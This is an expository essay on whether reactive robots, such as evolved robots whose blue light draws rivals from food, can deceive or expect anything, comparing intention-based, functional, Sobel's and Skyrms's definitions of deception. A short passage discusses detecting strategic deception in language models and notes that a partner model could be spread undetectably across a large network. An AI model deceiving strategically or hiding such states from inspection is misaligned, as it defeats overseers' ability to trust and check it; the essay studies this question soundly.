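# Whether simple reactive agents can deceive or have expectations about other agents

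## Reactive agents, models of others, and the two arguments

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) used simulated evolution to breed robots that switch on a blue light when they are far from the food in a walled arena. Other robots drive toward the light, so the signaling robot feeds with less of a crowd around it. The researchers bred the robots by copying the best feeders into each new generation with small random changes. They called this signaling deceptive.

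Philosophers, biologists and roboticists disagree about whether "deceptive" is the right word. The robot runs on fixed rules that lead from sensor input to action, and it has no description of the robots around it. Some people conclude that it cannot deceive anyone, and that "deceptive" only describes how the scene looks to an observer. Others hold that deception depends on what a signal does and why it persists, so the robot qualifies regardless of what is inside it. A related question is whether such a robot can expect anything of the others, for instance that they will come to the light.

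### What makes an agent reactive

A reactive agent acts on its current sensor input, with little or no stored state and no prediction. Its controller is the program or neural network that turns that input into action.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some of the simplest cases in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex explain each one. Vehicle 2a has two light sensors in front, and each makes the wheel on its own side turn faster as it receives more light. When a lamp is to the left, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. Vehicle 2b is the same except that each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so it swings toward the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer.

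In Vehicle 2a, the left wheel runs at speed kL and the right wheel at kR, where L and R are the light at the left and right sensors and k is a positive constant. The vehicle therefore turns left at a rate proportional to kR − kL. A lamp on the left makes L larger than R, so the rate is negative and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. Crossing the wires flips the sign, so the vehicle turns toward the lamp instead. If the lamp is dead ahead, L equals R, and the vehicle drives straight into it with either wiring.

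Braitenberg then invites the reader to watch the two vehicles for a while. He calls Vehicle 2a a "COWARD" and 2b "AGGRESSIVE", since 2b hits lamps "as if it wanted to destroy them". He applies the words "VALUES" and "KNOWLEDGE" to a later model, which has four pairs of sensors for different qualities of the environment. Braitenberg is partly joking, but even a builder who knows that nothing went into these machines except some wires ends up using psychological words. According to a review of the book from the University of York (1998), it is easiest to use them when you can watch the vehicles but can't see the wiring.

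In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks applied the same idea to real machines in a research program called behavior-based robotics. Older robots, known as deliberative, build a description of the objects around them and use it to plan. Brooks instead stacked simple layers that each connect sensors to motors fairly directly (one layer avoids obstacles, another wanders). In *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, Billing gives the example of a robot with eight proximity sensors and two wheels. Its controller has only ten quantities to work with, one for each sensor and motor, and none of them represents a wall or another robot.

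Brooks rejected explicit representations of goals and traditional AI schemes in which every object in the world has its own entry in the machine, but still allowed "representations which are partial models of the world." The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* (not Brooks's paper of the same title) takes this quotation from a later protest against Brooks's reputation for having banned internal representations altogether.

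"Reactive" comes in degrees. Vehicle 2a stores nothing. The light-emitting robots store a little. When one of them touches food, an input in its controller jumps to 1 and is then multiplied by 0.95 every 50 milliseconds. It falls to half its value in about 0.7 seconds and is below 5% after three seconds. Because of this brief memory, two robots with identical views of the arena can act differently. Other controllers are less reactive still because they have a lasting stored state, such as a switch for "carrying something", which can change the response to the same light for as long as it stays on.

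A predictive model requires more of an agent. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2019), in *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents*, define a prediction as information that arises inside the agent, matches the content of an external input, and comes before that input. An agent that makes predictions therefore needs an internal way to generate them. In their usage, a robot that learns from experience to turn around at walls is still reactive, because it has only learned what to do once its sensors fire. It stops being merely reactive when it acts on a stimulus that hasn't arrived yet.

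Whether a machine counts as reactive depends on what it does while it runs, and has little to do with how clever its behavior looks or where its rules came from. As Billing points out, an engineer can work out all of a planner's answers in advance and load them into the robot as a table of reactions.

### Models of others

A partner model is a stored description of another agent that the owner uses to predict what that agent will do or believe. Even a crude description counts. A robot that has stored "that one always turns left at walls" has a partner model because it can predict the other robot's path, even though it attributes no mental states to that robot. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires or knowledge to others, is more demanding. A robot would need something like it to store "that one did not see me move the food" and work out where the other robot will now look.

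In *Acting Deceptively*, Arkin (2016) presents an algorithm that chooses a robot's deceptive action using a model of the individual it is trying to deceive. The light-emitting robots have no such model. The same paper mentions a view that the use of deception indicates theory of mind. Whether it does depends on what counts as deception. If a controller with no model of anyone can deceive, then deception by an animal or a machine is poor evidence that it has a theory of mind.

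Both ideas rest on that of a representation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, guides action in its place, and can be wrong about it. A map is the standard example, since it can show a bridge that has fallen down. The decaying food trace is a less clear case. It guides action, and one could argue that it stands for nearby food and is wrong in a robot that another has just shoved off the food. Even then, it would represent food, not other robots. The controller also has inputs for blue light, which in that arena comes only from other robots, but those inputs track light that is present now and drop to zero when it goes out. Nothing in the controller represents what another robot will do next or what it believes. One can therefore deny that these robots model each other without deciding whether they represent anything at all.

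### The argument from missing models

The case against calling the robot a deceiver goes like this:

1. To deceive another is to aim at giving it a false belief.
2. An agent can aim at another's belief only if it represents that other.
3. The robot represents no one.
4. So the robot does not deceive, and the deception lies in an observer's description of it.

The opening premise reflects the traditional definition of deception, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The premise about aiming seems hard to deny if "aim" means intention in the full sense, because an intention has to be about something. The claim that the robot represents no one can be checked by inspecting the controller, which in a light-emitting robot consists of ten inputs, three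 outputs and the thirty weighted connections between them.

The last line contains two claims, and the one about the observer needs extra support. Clancey (1989) offers some in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, where he asks whether any robot's supposed knowledge is located in its memory, in the designer's specification, in the robot's relation to its environment, or in the statements of people who watch it. One of his examples is AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program. Viewers see figures standing in a garden, some in front of others. The program follows simple two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough empty space on the page, and viewers attribute depth to the result. According to the argument from missing models, observers attribute deceit to the agents in the arena in the same way.

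Relying too heavily on Clancey is a problem because Clancey uses "robot" for any cognitive model that runs as a computer program, explicitly including models of people. If the observer's part in the description were enough to show that the robot doesn't deceive, the same reasoning would cast doubt on much of what psychologists say about humans. The argument therefore needs the premise that the robot represents no one to distinguish the robot from humans.

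The deception might also belong to the designer. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, writes of robots that interact with people: "Technically, a robot cannot deceive, but it can be the tool of deception". Sætra bases this on responsibility rather than on robots' lack of models of others, arguing that some human always answers for what a robot does, even when nobody could have foreseen it. This account works well enough for a robot whose maker wanted to fool people. It fits the evolved robots badly, since the researchers only set up the arena and the scoring, and the misleading light emerged from selection. They may be responsible for the light, but they did not intend it to influence anyone's beliefs.

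### The argument from function

The case on the other side starts from a different idea of what deception is:

1. Deception is misleading that is no accident.
2. Selection, learning or design can make misleading no accident.
3. None of these requires the robot to represent those it misleads.
4. The robot's light misleads other robots, and selection preserved the behavior because it does.
5. So the robot deceives.

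The phrase "no accident" is meant to distinguish deception from error. If a robot's light flickered on because of a loose wire and another robot followed it to an empty corner, nobody would call that deceit. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that any acceptable account must make this distinction, and they think the traditional definition can't do so without requiring intentions. But that requirement excludes fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond, and which surely have no intentions about what those males believe. Artiga and Paternotte therefore replace intention with function. On their account, the flash is deceptive because it has the function of causing a misinformative state in the males.

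*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the same treatment to people. If the function of someone's behavior was to mislead another person, then it was no accident that the other person was misled, even if nobody intended it.

In an example from the encyclopedia article, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Lewis on Friday, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes to believe that the talk is on C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who allow for unintentional deception, can say that Steffi has deceived Paul. Thomas Carson, who requires an intention, would say only that Steffi misled him. The functional view does not require an intention, but it agrees with Carson about Steffi because nothing selected or designed the remark for its power to confuse. It therefore excludes most honest misunderstandings.

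The premise about selection is an empirical claim and could be false of a particular robot. Floreano and colleagues suggest reduced competition at the food as a potential explanation of why the signaling evolved. If some other cause kept the signaling in the population, a defender of the functional view would have to withdraw the judgment about that robot.

### Where the arguments part

The two sides can agree on how the robot works and still disagree about whether it deceives. A defender of the functional view can grant that aiming at a belief requires a representation of the believer, and that the robot has none, but deny that deceiving always involves aiming at a belief. Someone who argues from missing models can grant that selection preserved the light because it draws rivals away, but hold that a signal can be selected for misleading others without being deceitful. They disagree about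 the first premise of each argument, which concerns what must be added to a false impression to make it a deception, and examining the robot's mechanism won't settle that.

Each definition has a drawback, so the two may not be equally good. Anyone who defends the traditional definition must either say that fireflies don't deceive or credit them with thoughts about thoughts. Artiga and Paternotte consider this a serious problem, because they think an account of deception should, other things being equal, cover the cases that scientists and ordinary people call deception. But biologists who write of deceitful fireflies may be using a convenient figure of speech, in which case their usage proves little. The functional definition applies the word "deceive" to both a con artist and a device with thirty connection weights, so a reader may wrongly infer, for example, that the device would change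 its trick if its rivals caught on.

The traditional definition also requires the victim to have a false belief, which raises another problem. The robots that drive toward the light run on the same kind of controller as the robot that emits it. If thirty weights are too few for a robot to aim at causing a belief, they are presumably too few for it to have one. On a strict reading, then, no robot in that arena can be deceived, even if the signaling robot has an elaborate model of its partners. Defenders of the functional view avoid this problem only because they require the victim to have a misinformative state, which need not be a belief.

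Even if the functional view is right, whether the robot expects anything is a separate question. Selection over hundreds of generations may explain why a light draws rivals away, but that history lies outside the robot, and by most accounts an expectation is a state inside whoever has it. By the standard that Sinapayen and colleagues set for predictions, something in the robot would have to represent the rivals' approach before its sensors detected them. The light-emitting controller has no part that does this, so one can consistently hold that the robot deceives the others without expecting anything of them. Conversely, a robot that predicts another's path to keep out of its way has an expectation about that robot but misleads no one.

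## The case that deceiving requires a model of the one deceived

The simplest definition of deceiving someone, causing them to believe something false, is too broad. Dictionaries define it this way, without mentioning intentions or models. This definition implies that a white wall under a red lamp deceives anyone who sees it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also implies that people deceive others whenever they pass on an honest mistake and someone believes them.

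### What the intention clause does

The intention clause in the traditional definition excludes both cases. A wall has no intentions, and people who pass on an honest mistake mean to tell the truth, so they mislead without deceiving. Since Chisholm and Feehan leave the clause out, philosophers who want it can't defend it just by appealing to what "deceive" means. They have to argue that a definition with the clause classifies cases better, and their best evidence is honest mistakes.

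The clause doesn't exclude robots as such, but to deceive, a robot would need an intention about what another agent believes. The traditional definition isn't limited to human beings, and the encyclopedia mentions chimpanzees, dogs and infants as possible cases. The definition doesn't require language either, since you can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if leaving on holiday.

Later refinements of the definition clarify what the deceiver has to represent. Carson considers a version in which the deceiver need not believe that the claim is false. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Many would say that he deceived her. Michael doesn't need to know anything about the bridge to do this, but he still has to aim at what Gertrude believes.

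In the encyclopedia article, James Mahon considers a further condition, that the deceiver must produce evidence that leads the victim to the false belief. Under this condition, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he makes him believe in vampires in England by operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book that claims to prove they exist and Ben reads it and is convinced. To produce such evidence on purpose, Andrew needs at least a rough idea of what Ben would accept as evidence, so he needs a model of how Ben reasons as well as a goal for what Ben ends up believing.

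### Sobel's definition

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deception using a model in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver sees only the sender's message. Some messages have an accepted meaning, and a message is a lie if that meaning excludes the true state. You can therefore identify a lie without knowing anything about the receiver. But deception requires what Sobel calls a "theory of mind", because the sender must have a model of how the audience will interpret the message.

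Write μ(·|m) for the receiver's belief after message m, meaning the probability that the receiver gives to each possible state. Message m is deceptive in the true state θ if the sender could have sent some other message n such that

μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1,

where ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all, and μ(θ|n) is above zero. In other words, the belief that m produces is the belief that n would have produced, diluted with something completely false.

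One of Sobel's examples has two states and two messages, and can be retold as a used-car sale. The buyer thinks a car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The seller, who knows which, always calls a sound car "sound" and tosses a coin to decide whether to call a faulty one "sound" or "faulty". Out of 100 cars, 50 are sound, and 25 of the faulty ones are also called "sound", so a buyer who knows how the seller behaves and hears "sound" will put the chance of a fault at 25 in 75, or one third. If the seller had said "faulty", the buyer would have been certain of the fault. Calling a faulty car "sound" is therefore deceptive by the formula (with p = 1/3), even though the buyer has reasoned perfectly.

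In this framework, lying and deceiving can occur separately. If every seller exaggerated by exactly one grade and every buyer corrected for it, the sellers would be lying but would deceive nobody. A seller who hummed one of two tunes instead of speaking could deceive without lying, since the tunes have no accepted meaning. Nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores all messages.

Sobel's definition is also broader than the traditional one because it counts some concealment as deception. Under it, a sender who could credibly reveal everything but reveals only part is being deceptive, because a fuller message would have left the receiver with a better belief. Mahon is more doubtful about similar cases. If you hide a newspaper page so that someone won't read about an earthquake, you have arguably kept them ignorant without deceiving them.

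Sobel's formula less clearly supports the need for a theory of mind. In the formula, μ is the receiver's belief. Sobel explains that the sender's view of that belief is what matters, but the formula works equally well if an outsider measures how the receiver responds and uses that measurement instead. The sender then needs no model of anyone. Sobel wants to understand goal-oriented actors who choose what to communicate, and it is natural to assume that they have a model of their audience, but that doesn't show that every deceiver has one.

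Sobel also compares the definition with the guidelines of the US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising. To count as deceptive, a practice must mislead consumers who act reasonably and must have a material effect on them. None of these conditions concerns the seller's state of mind. That omission makes sense for a regulator that wants to protect consumers, but someone deciding whether to call the seller a cheat has good reason to consider what the seller was thinking.

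### Deceivers with a model built in

Logicians and computer scientists often include the sender's mental states in their definitions. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic that represents what agents believe and intend. Icard and Fervari (2024) define misdirection as intentionally causing a misrepresentation, but they also say that visual examples abound in nature, among other places. If those include insects that look like leaves, the definition excludes some of their own examples. Formal definitions don't have to include intentions, though. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalize the varieties described by Chisholm and Feehan and also study intended deception.

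The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell give the most detailed argument for mind-reading in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (2014). They imagine a conversation at an office water cooler. Jones mentions that Smith is about to become a vice president, and Pratt replies that Smith got the job by flattering the boss. Jones thinks Smith earned it. Pratt may sincerely believe what he said, he may be lying, or he may neither know nor care whether it is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. Jones can correct Pratt if he is sincere, but otherwise should find out what Pratt is trying to achieve. Since Pratt's words are the same in every case, Jones needs a model of Pratt's beliefs and goals to tell which case he is in.

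Isaac and Bridewell represent this with models inside models. Jones's model of himself contains a model of Pratt, which can contain Pratt's model of Jones. In their analysis of pandering, Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe the story about flattery. In their view, an utterance is deceptive because of an ulterior motive, a goal that the speaker ranks above the usual norms of conversation. They prefer this to an "intent to deceive" because the false belief is often only a means to another goal. For example, Pratt might want to start a feud between Jones and Smith so that Pratt gets the next promotion.

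This mostly supports a claim about the listener. Jones needs a model of Pratt to distinguish a lie from a mistake, but it doesn't follow that Pratt needs a model of Jones to deceive him. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac likewise ask what an agent needs to detect and reason about deception. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell extended the claim to deceivers by listing a theory of mind among the capacities needed for "recognising or engaging in" deception, but his example was again about a car buyer who detects a salesperson's lie.

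Isaac and Bridewell's account of bullshit suggests that the extended claim is too strong. On their account, a bullshitter has some goal that overrides the norm of truthfulness, but that goal need not concern the listener's mind. Pratt, for example, might simply enjoy arguing at the water cooler. The light-emitting robot still wouldn't count as deceptive, but the reason would be that it has no norms for a motive to override.

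Even detecting deception may not require understanding the deceiver. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a way to detect that a more sophisticated opponent is deceiving them, even if they can't work out how.

Other researchers have built programs that deceive by modeling their targets. Belief-desire-intention agents store what they believe, what they want and what they have decided to do, and use all three to choose an action. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020), Ștefan Sarkadi describes deceivers of this kind that also have a theory of mind. One is a car dealer that gives buyers false beliefs so that they buy the car it wants to sell. Another estimates its chance of success from how much the target trusts it, how confident it is in its model of the target, and how well it communicates. The light-emitting robot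 can't make this estimate because it has no model of its target.

These programs show that a partner model can make a deceiver more flexible. They can't show that deception requires one, because Sarkadi defines deception from the start as an intention to make a target believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Very skeptical agents turned out to be prone to "unintended deception", presumably because they reject true statements from speakers who mean well. This isn't deception by Sarkadi's definition, but Sarkadi includes the category because it matters for deciding when to hold an agent responsible.

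*Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals* makes the strongest claim, that every deception exploits the deceiver's model of its target. But the paper draws on the work of professional deceivers, whom you would expect to study their targets. In *Lies and Deception*, the roboticist Alan Wagner instead adopts a definition based on benefit to the communicator, which includes camouflage and so doesn't require a model.

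### What "imposed by observers" can mean

People who deny that the light-emitting robot deceives often say that observers impose the deception on it. That is false if it means that nothing misleading happens unless somebody is watching. A robot that follows a blue light away from food ends up somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have gone and has less time to feed. The simulation uses the robot's score to select which controllers to copy, whether or not anyone is watching. To check that the light is responsible, you can rerun the trial from the same starting positions with the lamp disabled and compare the results.

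It could also mean that the sender is a deceiver only in an observer's description of it. This is a more serious claim, but every description comes from an observer, even a robot's weight in grams, and facts about the robot can still make a description true or false. If the traditional definition is right, the relevant fact is whether the robot intends to cause a false belief. It has no such intention, so calling it a deceiver is a mistake. Clancey's point about observers may help explain why people make that mistake, but the argument that it is a mistake depends on the definition and on what is inside the controller.

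In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan offered a rule for avoiding such mistakes, known as Morgan's canon. We shouldn't explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan had watched his dog Tony open a garden gate by accident, lifting the latch with his head, and gradually get faster at it. A visitor who saw only the practiced trick might have thought that Tony understood latches. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't credit the robot with a plan to fool its rivals when thirty fixed weights explain why it lights up.

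Morgan's canon is most useful when nobody can see the mechanism, and here anyone can read the weights. The canon also applies only to mental faculties, and it can't settle whether deceiving is a mental act. If deceiving just means sending a signal whose function is to mislead, as in functional accounts, then calling the robot a deceiver doesn't credit it with any higher faculty and is consistent with the canon.

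The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance can be used against the claim that observers impose the deception. Someone who takes this stance toward a system predicts its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, which predicts what a thing will do from what it is for. Although the observer chooses to take the intentional stance, the system's behavior determines whether the predictions are correct. If they reliably are, then in Dennett's view the system really has beliefs and desires, even if nothing inside it resembles a belief or a desire.

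One can accept Dennett's view and still think that "it intends to deceive" is a poor description of this robot. If we say that the robot wants the food for itself and wants its rivals to look elsewhere, we correctly predict that it will light up away from the food. But we would also expect it to save its light for times when a rival could see it, and to drop the trick once its rivals learned to avoid the light. The robot's blue-light inputs don't register a rival whose own lamp is off, and it can't learn, because its weights stay fixed for life. The design stance makes the correct prediction without the incorrect ones.

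The essay *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* applies a similar test to language models. Strategic deception depends on the deceiver's beliefs about what others think, so a strategic deceiver would act differently in different circumstances. A model trained to say that the sky is green in all circumstances therefore isn't strategically deceptive.

The same essay warns against trying to settle the question by looking inside the machine. A chess program that searches through possible moves may know that one move is better than another, although no single part of the program stores that fact. A partner model could be spread through a network in the same way. This isn't a serious worry for the light-emitting robot, because its controller stores nothing about a rival from one moment to the next. But in a network with billions of weights, failing to find a partner model is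 much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

### Habit and honest error

A shop assistant who has told customers "that's the last one" for twenty years might now say it automatically, without thinking of the customer, and people still hurry to buy. Most of us would say that the assistant deceives them. If deceiving requires a model of the victim, that model must exist somewhere other than in what the assistant is thinking at the time.

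The evidence that a shop assistant has a model of what customers believe is in what the assistant could do if necessary. An assistant who sees a customer come out of the stockroom will probably not tell that customer that an item is the last one, because the model can interrupt the habit. Sobel seems to allow for this, since he requires only that the sender be able to work out how an action influences the receiver. Morgan's canon allows for it too, since Morgan later explained that the canon permits a higher explanation when there is independent evidence of the higher faculty, as there is with shop assistants.

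Isaac and Bridewell mention a case that their framework can't yet fully represent. Caretakers with Munchausen syndrome by proxy try to convince doctors that someone in their care is ill, but have no access to their own motive. This suggests that people can deceive without knowing why they do it. But the caretakers still aim to deceive the doctors, so the case doesn't show that someone can deceive without any thought of the person being deceived.

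Now suppose that the habit is so rigid that the assistant says "that's the last one" even to a customer who has just seen forty more in the stockroom. The assistant now adjusts to the victim no better than the robot does. It still seems more natural to call this deceiving than merely misleading, because the assistant started doing it to fool people. But then the remark is deceptive because of its history, since nothing in the assistant's present state of mind aims at anyone's belief. Someone who holds the functional view will ask why a history of selection can't do the same for a robot. A defender of the traditional view can consistently reply that only the assistant's history includes an intention, but this gives up the claim that a deceiver must be using a model of the victim at the time.

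A machine can also have an accurate partner model and mislead by mistake. For example, a warehouse robot might correctly predict that its partner will go to whichever shelf it points at. It tries to send the partner to a full shelf, but a faulty sensor makes it point at an empty one. The accurate model helps it mislead the partner, but the traditional definition is right not to count this as deception, because the robot didn't intend to cause a false belief. So finding a partner model in a machine that has misled someone isn't enough to show that it deceived them.

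Sobel's definition and the traditional one give different results if the example is changed slightly. The robot now turns off its lamp to save power, correctly predicting that its partner will take the darkness to mean that a full shelf is empty, though it has no wish for the partner to believe this. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because the false belief is only a side effect, but Sobel's formula does, because the robot could have given its partner a more accurate belief by leaving the lamp on. Sobel informally describes deception as a deliberate attempt, but the formula has no term for what the sender wants. It therefore gives little support to the premise that deceivers aim at false beliefs, which is where the argument from missing models starts, since a sender can satisfy the formula by merely foreseeing a false belief.

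## Signaling games: misleading without minds

Sobel's formula still includes the receiver's belief. In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined deception in a very similar game using only frequencies and payoffs, because he wanted a theory that also covered creatures with no mental life, such as bacteria. If his definition works, one robot can mislead another in a measurable sense even though neither believes anything.

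### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signaling game in *Convention* (1969). As in Sobel's version, the sender knows the state of the world and the receiver sees only the sender's signal. The receiver then acts, and the state and the act together determine each player's payoff.

In this game, the sender's strategy is a list that gives a signal for each state, and the receiver's is a list that gives an act for each signal. Some entries may involve chance, such as "in state 2, send signal 1 with probability 2/9". A reactive controller can follow such a list without any description of the other player.

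David Lewis assumed rational players who know about each other's rationality. Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012) explains that Skyrms showed natural selection can produce and maintain the same kind of signaling. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Peter Lewis, describes the process with urns. Each state has an urn of colored balls, with one color for each signal. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball at random from its urn and sends the signal of that color. The urn gains balls of that color if the signal brings a high payoff and loses some if the payoff is low. After many rounds, the urns contain mostly balls for signals with high payoffs, without anyone having thought about the receiver.

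The players are at an equilibrium when neither could do better by changing its own list while the other's stays the same.

### Skyrms's measure and definition

The information that a signal m carries about a state q is

I(m, q) = log₂( P(q | m) / P(q) ).

P(q) is how often the world is in state q, and P(q | m) is how often it is in q when a sender sends signal m. If P(q | m) is twice P(q), the signal carries 1 bit about q. If the two are equal, it carries 0 bits, and if P(q | m) is half P(q), it carries −1 bit.

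As Godfrey-Smith points out, when Skyrms says that a signal "moves" probabilities, he means only that a state's frequency when the signal is sent differs from its overall frequency. You could find both frequencies by watching a population and counting. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, likewise stresses that these are objective probabilities and that the receiver need not have any degrees of belief. They depend on how common each state is and on the senders' habits, not on what the receivers are like.

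For Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Senders deceive when they systematically send misinformation that benefits them at the receivers' expense. To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what that player would have received if the receiver had known the state.

### Game 1

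Fallis and Lewis test the definition on one of Skyrms's own games, which they call Game 1 and retell as a story about a simple animal species. Equal numbers of females are terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. A female signals to a male, who chooses where they mate. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dry land (A1) | Water (A2) | Beach (A3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial (S1) | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
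| Amphibious (S2) | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic (S3) | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females both send signal M1, while aquatic females send M2. A male who receives M1 is equally likely to be facing a terrestrial or an amphibious female. Going to dry land or to water would give him an average payoff of 5, but going to the beach gives him 8, so selection favors males who go to the beach. Every female now gets the maximum payoff of 10, and the system is at equilibrium.

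An amphibious female who sends M1 raises the probability of a false state, that she is terrestrial, from 1/3 to 1/2, an increase of log₂(1.5), or 0.585 bits. She gets 10 and the male gets 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, and she would have got 2 and he 10. Skyrms's definition therefore counts M1 as deceptive. Skyrms used a modified version of this game, in which every signal works like M1, to argue against Immanuel Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

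Fallis and Lewis think that this result is wrong, and they give the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, but nobody would say that seeing the empty third cup misled you. M1 changes the probabilities in the same way. It rules out "aquatic" and raises the log probabilities of the true state and the remaining false state by 0.585 bits each.

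Fallis had already argued in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that signals like M1 merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Godfrey-Smith agrees: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." M1 therefore looks like concealment rather than deception.

### A different measure of misleading

Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. They leave open how to measure accuracy, because specialists disagree. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier rule adds up the squared gaps between each state's probability and its truth value (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better. M1 makes the probabilities more accurate by either rule, since the true state's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the Brier score falls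 from 0.67 to 0.5.

The choice of rule can matter, though. A reader's comment under the online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest point the opposite way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south", and the searcher walks south. The probability of north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, so by the logarithmic rule the witness hasn't misled the searcher. By the Brier rule the witness has, because the score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89. The Brier rule seems better here, because its score reflects how much probability has become concentrated on one wrong direction.

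Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit. The benefit requirement is meant to explain why misleading signals persist. In another of their games, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would have gotten 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's standard. But a different signal would get her 12. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, so a benefit in Skyrms's sense doesn't explain why a signal persists. In a third game, a misleading signal gets the sender 5, which is less than the 10 she would get from a fully informed receiver but more than the 2 she would get from her only other signal. Selection makes this misleading signal more common, yet Skyrms's definition excludes it.

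They would drop the receiver's loss from the definition because it doesn't explain why a signal persists and it excludes white lies. Skyrms also didn't think much depended on this condition. Artiga and Paternotte reject benefit conditions altogether.

Fallis and Lewis do find deception in Game 1 if the females use a different strategy. Terrestrial females send M1 seven times in nine and M2 otherwise, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send a third signal. When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability of her true type falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the probability that she is terrestrial rises to 7/9. Males still do best by going to the beach, which earns them 8, compared with about 7.8 for dry land, so this is also an equilibrium. The example proves that misleading signals can persist at equilibrium, but it is a weak case of deception because males go to the beach after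 either signal, so the female gains nothing from sending the misleading one.

### A light that usually means food

In an invented example closer to the robots, an arena has 100 places, 30 of which have food. Robots light their lamps at 15 of the places with food and, through error, at 10 of the empty ones. The probability of food is therefore 15/25 = 0.6 at a lit place, compared with 0.3 at a random place, so a light carries log₂(0.6/0.3) = 1 bit about food. Robots that drive toward lights get more food than robots that don't.

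Now a new kind of robot appears, which lights its lamp only at empty places and then feeds elsewhere with less competition. Its light raises the probability of "food here" from 0.3 to 0.6 (an increase of 1 bit) when there is no food, and lowers the probability of the true state, "empty", from 0.7 to 0.4. Because there are only two states, this is misleading by any measure of accuracy. The sender gains and the robots that follow the light lose, so the sender deceives them by Skyrms's definition. If the habit spreads through selection, this is also deception by Fallis and Lewis's standard.

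As the new robots spread, lights appear at more of the empty places:

| Places with food and a light | Empty places with a light | Probability of food, given a light | Information about food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.60 | 1 bit |
| 15 | 20 | 0.43 | 0.51 bits |
| 15 | 35 | 0.30 | 0 bits |

In the last row a place with a light is no more likely to have food than any other place. The light carries no information, so by the formula it misleads nobody. (Researchers have measured a decline of this kind among evolved robots.)

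But suppose that one robot's controller still steers it toward every light. It wastes as much time driving to an empty place as it did before, and only how often lights mark food in the rest of the arena has changed. The formula describes the habits of the senders as a group, so it doesn't capture the fact that this robot is following a rule that made sense only when lights meant food. Selection will no longer favor the rule, and once it is gone, senders will gain nothing from their lights. Until then, a sender benefits from the robot's mistake even though the formula shows no deception.

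### Deception that has become common

The same problem arises in a example from *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, in which a male firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. The first predator to imitate the flash plainly misleads him, since the flash lowers the probability of a predator almost to 0 when one is there. Once all predators flash, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, both double what they were before the flash. A predator's flash now raises the probability of the true state, so by the accuracy test it isn't misleading.

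Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion. They grant that the predator's flash seems deceptive, but say it is only sneaky, because it withholds part of the truth. They prefer this to a definition that would classify the empty cup as misleading.

But their conclusion depends on how one divides the world into states. If the only states are "mate here" and "no mate here", the predator's flash lowers the probability of the true state from 2/3 to 1/3, so it is misleading by every measure. The two-state version fits a male who only needs to know whether a mate is there, but the three-state version is also reasonable, since a predator is far worse for him than an empty area. The modeler has to choose between them, so the verdict depends on an observer's decision more than defenders of a purely functional view might like.

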